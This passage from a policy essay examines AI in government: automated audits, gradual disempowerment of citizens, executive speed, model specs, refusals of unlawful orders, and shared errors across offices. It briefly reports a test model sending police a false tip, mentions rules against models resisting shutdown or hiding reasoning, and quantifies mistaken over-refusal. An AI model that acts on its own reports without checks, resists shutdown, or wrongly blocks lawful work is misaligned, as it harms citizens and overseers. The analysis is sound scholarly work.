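A system that applied a clear rule to every applicant could have prevented what the registrars and licence examiners did. But automation does not always reduce bias. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe software that the US tax service uses to open audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The service automated these audits because the returns were simple enough for fixed rules, and this contributed to a high audit rate among Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to take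 account of circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. They may be right, but somebody would still have to decide whom to audit.

Bribery and prejudice cause harm across thousands of routine decisions, but officials' refusals to follow orders matter most in a few exceptional cases. A government could therefore automate licence applications and still require a person to approve any tax investigation that a politician requests.

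### Why a state might need its citizens less

Refusals and strikes work because a government needs the people who refuse or strike. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this idea from officials to citizens in general. Their argument about states has five steps:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights.
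2. A state that depends less on its citizens can pay less attention to them. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, are the main example.
3. AI could replace each of these contributions. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers, and AI systems could draft and apply the law.
4. Governments will want to make these changes, because rival states are making them, because AI is cheaper, and because AI officials would not take bribes or build up power of their own.
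5. Citizens could therefore lose influence over the state while elections continue and public services even improve.

Kulveit and colleagues call this last condition relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, the state stops serving human interests at all. Either can happen without a rogue AI or a plot, because each step makes sense to the people who take it.

Replacing people with AI goes beyond the hollow state thesis, in which people outside government still do the work. Arizona's therapists paid taxes and voted, and the state could not treat patients without them. Making the state less hollow can also reduce its need for people. An agency that replaces a contractor with its own copy of an open-weight model becomes less hollow by Milward's measure, because fewer organisations stand between it and the work. But it also needs fewer people, so owning the model does not solve the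 problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The argument is conceptual, and its best historical evidence is the comparison with oil states. Norway has received large oil revenues since the 1970s and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, as many countries will have if AI profits replace taxes on wages. But Norway kept human officials, police officers and judges, so its experience tests only part of the argument. The change in taxation is also a long way off. In 2024 individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

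### Whether elections and courts would be enough

Politicians compete for retired people's votes, even though many retired people receive more from the government than they pay in tax and few of them work for it. Elections can therefore protect people whose labour the government does not need. Courts can also enforce the rights of people who have never paid tax.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such institutions can keep one another in check. For example, a government that taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income would reduce poverty but also gain power over people who depended on the payments. Pensioners again suggest that dependence need not make voters weak, but they live in states where people still count the votes and carry out the results.

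In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and Raffensperger refused. Courts are similarly vulnerable because they rely on other officials to carry out their rulings. Elections and law depend on some people being willing to apply the rules against the government's wishes, even though they do not depend on the state needing millions of workers.

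This narrows the disagreement. A country could automate most of its benefits administration and still keep people in charge of counting votes, deciding cases and commanding the police. It is much harder to say whether a few thousand people in such posts could resist a determined government without a larger workforce behind them. Kapp's failure doesn't settle the question, because he faced both uncooperative officials and a general strike.

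### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues ask how artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, would change the balance of power between the state and society. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the two are roughly balanced. Bullock and colleagues worry about both a "despotic Leviathan", a state that is too strong, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

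The first danger is that AI could make monitoring so cheap that a government can watch every camera and punish every minor offence, including those that officers now ignore. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Police would seem harsh if they enforced the rule this strictly against people. Bullock and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because automatic enforcement could expose badly written laws and force politicians to change them.

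The second danger is that private actors may have better AI than the government. They could use it to create complicated financial structures or false identities that officials can't work out. Organisations built around thousands of AI agents might outcompete public institutions. Even honest use could overwhelm an agency. Suppose AI makes appeals so easy to write that a benefits office receives 50,000 a year instead of 5,000. If the number of staff stays the same, a claimant with a good case could wait years for someone to read it.

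Protecting against one danger can make the other worse. A ban on AI in benefits offices would limit the government's power over claimants, but it would leave officials to read 50,000 appeals by hand. Bullock and colleagues favour institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and technologies that protect privacy. Their account is useful for examining how a particular proposal would affect both dangers. It does not predict which way a country will move, since AI could push it in either direction.

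### Executive power and the time to object

O'Keefe and colleagues are concerned mainly with the first danger, and with the executive branch. They start from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the US president relative to Congress and the courts. The executive branch runs most federal programmes, so it has the most uses for AI. It can also act on one person's orders, while Congress needs a majority.

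The speed of AI agents matters as well as their obedience. Suppose an agency unlawfully decides to stop 80,000 disability payments. Human caseworkers might need months to process the files, giving claimants time to ask a judge to intervene. AI agents could finish overnight, and claimants would have to seek their money after the payments had stopped. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI agents acting online might hide that they work for the government, so victims would not know whom to sue.

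The three do not oppose all use of AI in government. They accept that the present bureaucracy is inefficient and that helping a president carry out policies has benefits. Their article sets out questions for researchers, such as whether AI systems could automatically obey court orders, answer subpoenas from Congress or report abuses to it. They also ask which kinds of bureaucratic friction protect liberty and which only waste time.

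Congress could solve part of the problem of speed with a simple rule requiring agencies to give notice before an automated decision takes away an existing benefit, and to wait long enough for people to go to court. Automatic reporting is a harder problem because an AI system can be wrong about what happened. One of Anthropic's models sent police a false tip during testing, so someone would need to check such reports before acting on them.

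### Whose instructions an AI system follows

A contractor's employee takes instructions from her employer, but she also has to obey the law herself. If she falsifies a claim, she can go to prison even if her manager told her to do it. US law also protects contractors' employees from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing on federal contracts.

A court cannot imprison an AI model, and how a model responds to an unlawful instruction depends largely on its training. Some AI companies publish standards for the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

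In a benefits agency, the "developer" in this sense would usually be the integrator that built the claims system, and the official would be the user. The integrator's instructions would then take priority over those of the official who has to answer for the decision. The agency could correct this by writing the system's instructions itself or by requiring the integrator to get them approved.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the top-level rules put more emphasis on not breaking "applicable laws" than they did in the previous version. Models should also point out disagreements, accept correction and shutdown, and not get round a prohibition by delegating the task. They may warn people about a bad choice but should not replace human judgement with their own. OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that it does not want its models to pursue the good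 of humanity autonomously, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page document is about keeping humans in control, and Microsoft intends to use it in developing models from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft would bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Both rules make a model easier for a government to oversee, but also easier to replace if it objects to an order.

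These standards differ from an employee's legal duties in two ways. First, a company can rewrite them without a vote in any legislature. In October, for example, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions to a level that users can override. Second, the standards describe what developers are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted by the German technology site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). An employee may also break the law, but a court can then enforce it against her.

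### Whether a model should refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who could have refused an unlawful order, training models to refuse such orders would restore some of the lost protection. A refusal would not violate the government's democratic mandate, because winning an election does not entitle a president to break the law.

Someone has to decide what the law requires, and courts often disagree, as they did over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If a supplier's model makes the decision, a company that nobody elected could block a lawful policy. A model's mistaken refusal could also stop the same work in every office that uses it, whereas one official's delays a single file.

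This problem is worse when unlawful instructions are rare. Suppose an agency gives a model a million instructions a year, of which 100 are unlawful. The model refuses 90 percent of the unlawful ones and only 1 percent of the lawful ones. That amounts to 90 unlawful instructions and 9,999 lawful ones, so more than 99 percent of its refusals are mistakes.

Such a model would be a poor final judge, but it could be useful for raising an alarm. It could decline to act, give its reasons and send the instruction to a named official, who could carry it out under her own name. About 40 cases would reach officials each working day, which a large agency could manage. A copy of each refusal could go to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the agency. Walters's refusal mattered partly because he kept the list and Congress later saw it. If an agency can switch models after a refusal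 and delete the log, the refusal achieves little.

A stricter rule makes sense for orders that would cause irreversible harm, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, because wrongly refusing one does much less harm than wrongly obeying it. Even then, no government should rely on the model alone, because an agency with its own copy of an open-weight model could train it not to refuse.

Goodwin and Salem have another reason to be uncomfortable with leaving such limits to suppliers. They think the public should worry that Anthropic's resolve, rather than the law, stopped the Pentagon from using the company's models in autonomous weapons. They propose that Congress either forbid contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it does not use AI for these purposes. A model that refused such work would then be applying a limit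 set by elected politicians. This seems a better basis for refusal than a developer's standard, but it offers little protection if Congress does not act.

### The same mistake in fifty offices

Replacing many officials with one model also removes their differences of judgement. As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 people who qualify for help each apply to 50 offices. Every office checks whether applicants are medically able to work, and each wrongly refuses 2 percent of them.

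| | Offices err independently | All offices use one model and make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with no wrong refusals | about 3,640 | 9,800 |
| People with five or more | about 30 | 200 |
| People refused by all 50 offices | 0 | 200 |

The total number of errors is the same in both cases, but the errors are spread differently across applicants. When offices make errors independently, most applicants are wrongly refused at least once, but almost all of them could get help by trying another office. When the offices share a model, far fewer applicants are wrongly refused, but the same 200 are refused at every office, perhaps because they all have a rare disease that the model does not recognise.

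Shared errors are also harder to find by comparing offices. Suppose two offices decide the same 1,000 applications and each wrongly refuses 20 people. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 39 applications, and each disagreement will expose a mistake. If they use the same model, they will refuse the same 20 people and agree on all 1,000 applications. The agency might even take their agreement as evidence that the decisions were sound.

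Real offices fall somewhere between these extremes. Human officials share training, manuals and prejudices, as Louisiana's registrars did, and Robodebt applied one faulty formula to everyone without using an AI model. Offices that use the same model may give it different instructions, and the model can answer the same question differently on different days. Shared errors can also be easier to fix, because once somebody finds the fault, a single correction can fix it in all 50 offices, whereas independent offices would each have to find their own mistakes.

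An appeal helps only if whoever decides it can reach a different answer. If the appeals office used the same model with the same documents, it would wrongly refuse the same 200 people again. A different model that shared half of the first one's errors would overturn 100 of those refusals. A person would need to read the other 100 files, preferably before seeing either model's decision.
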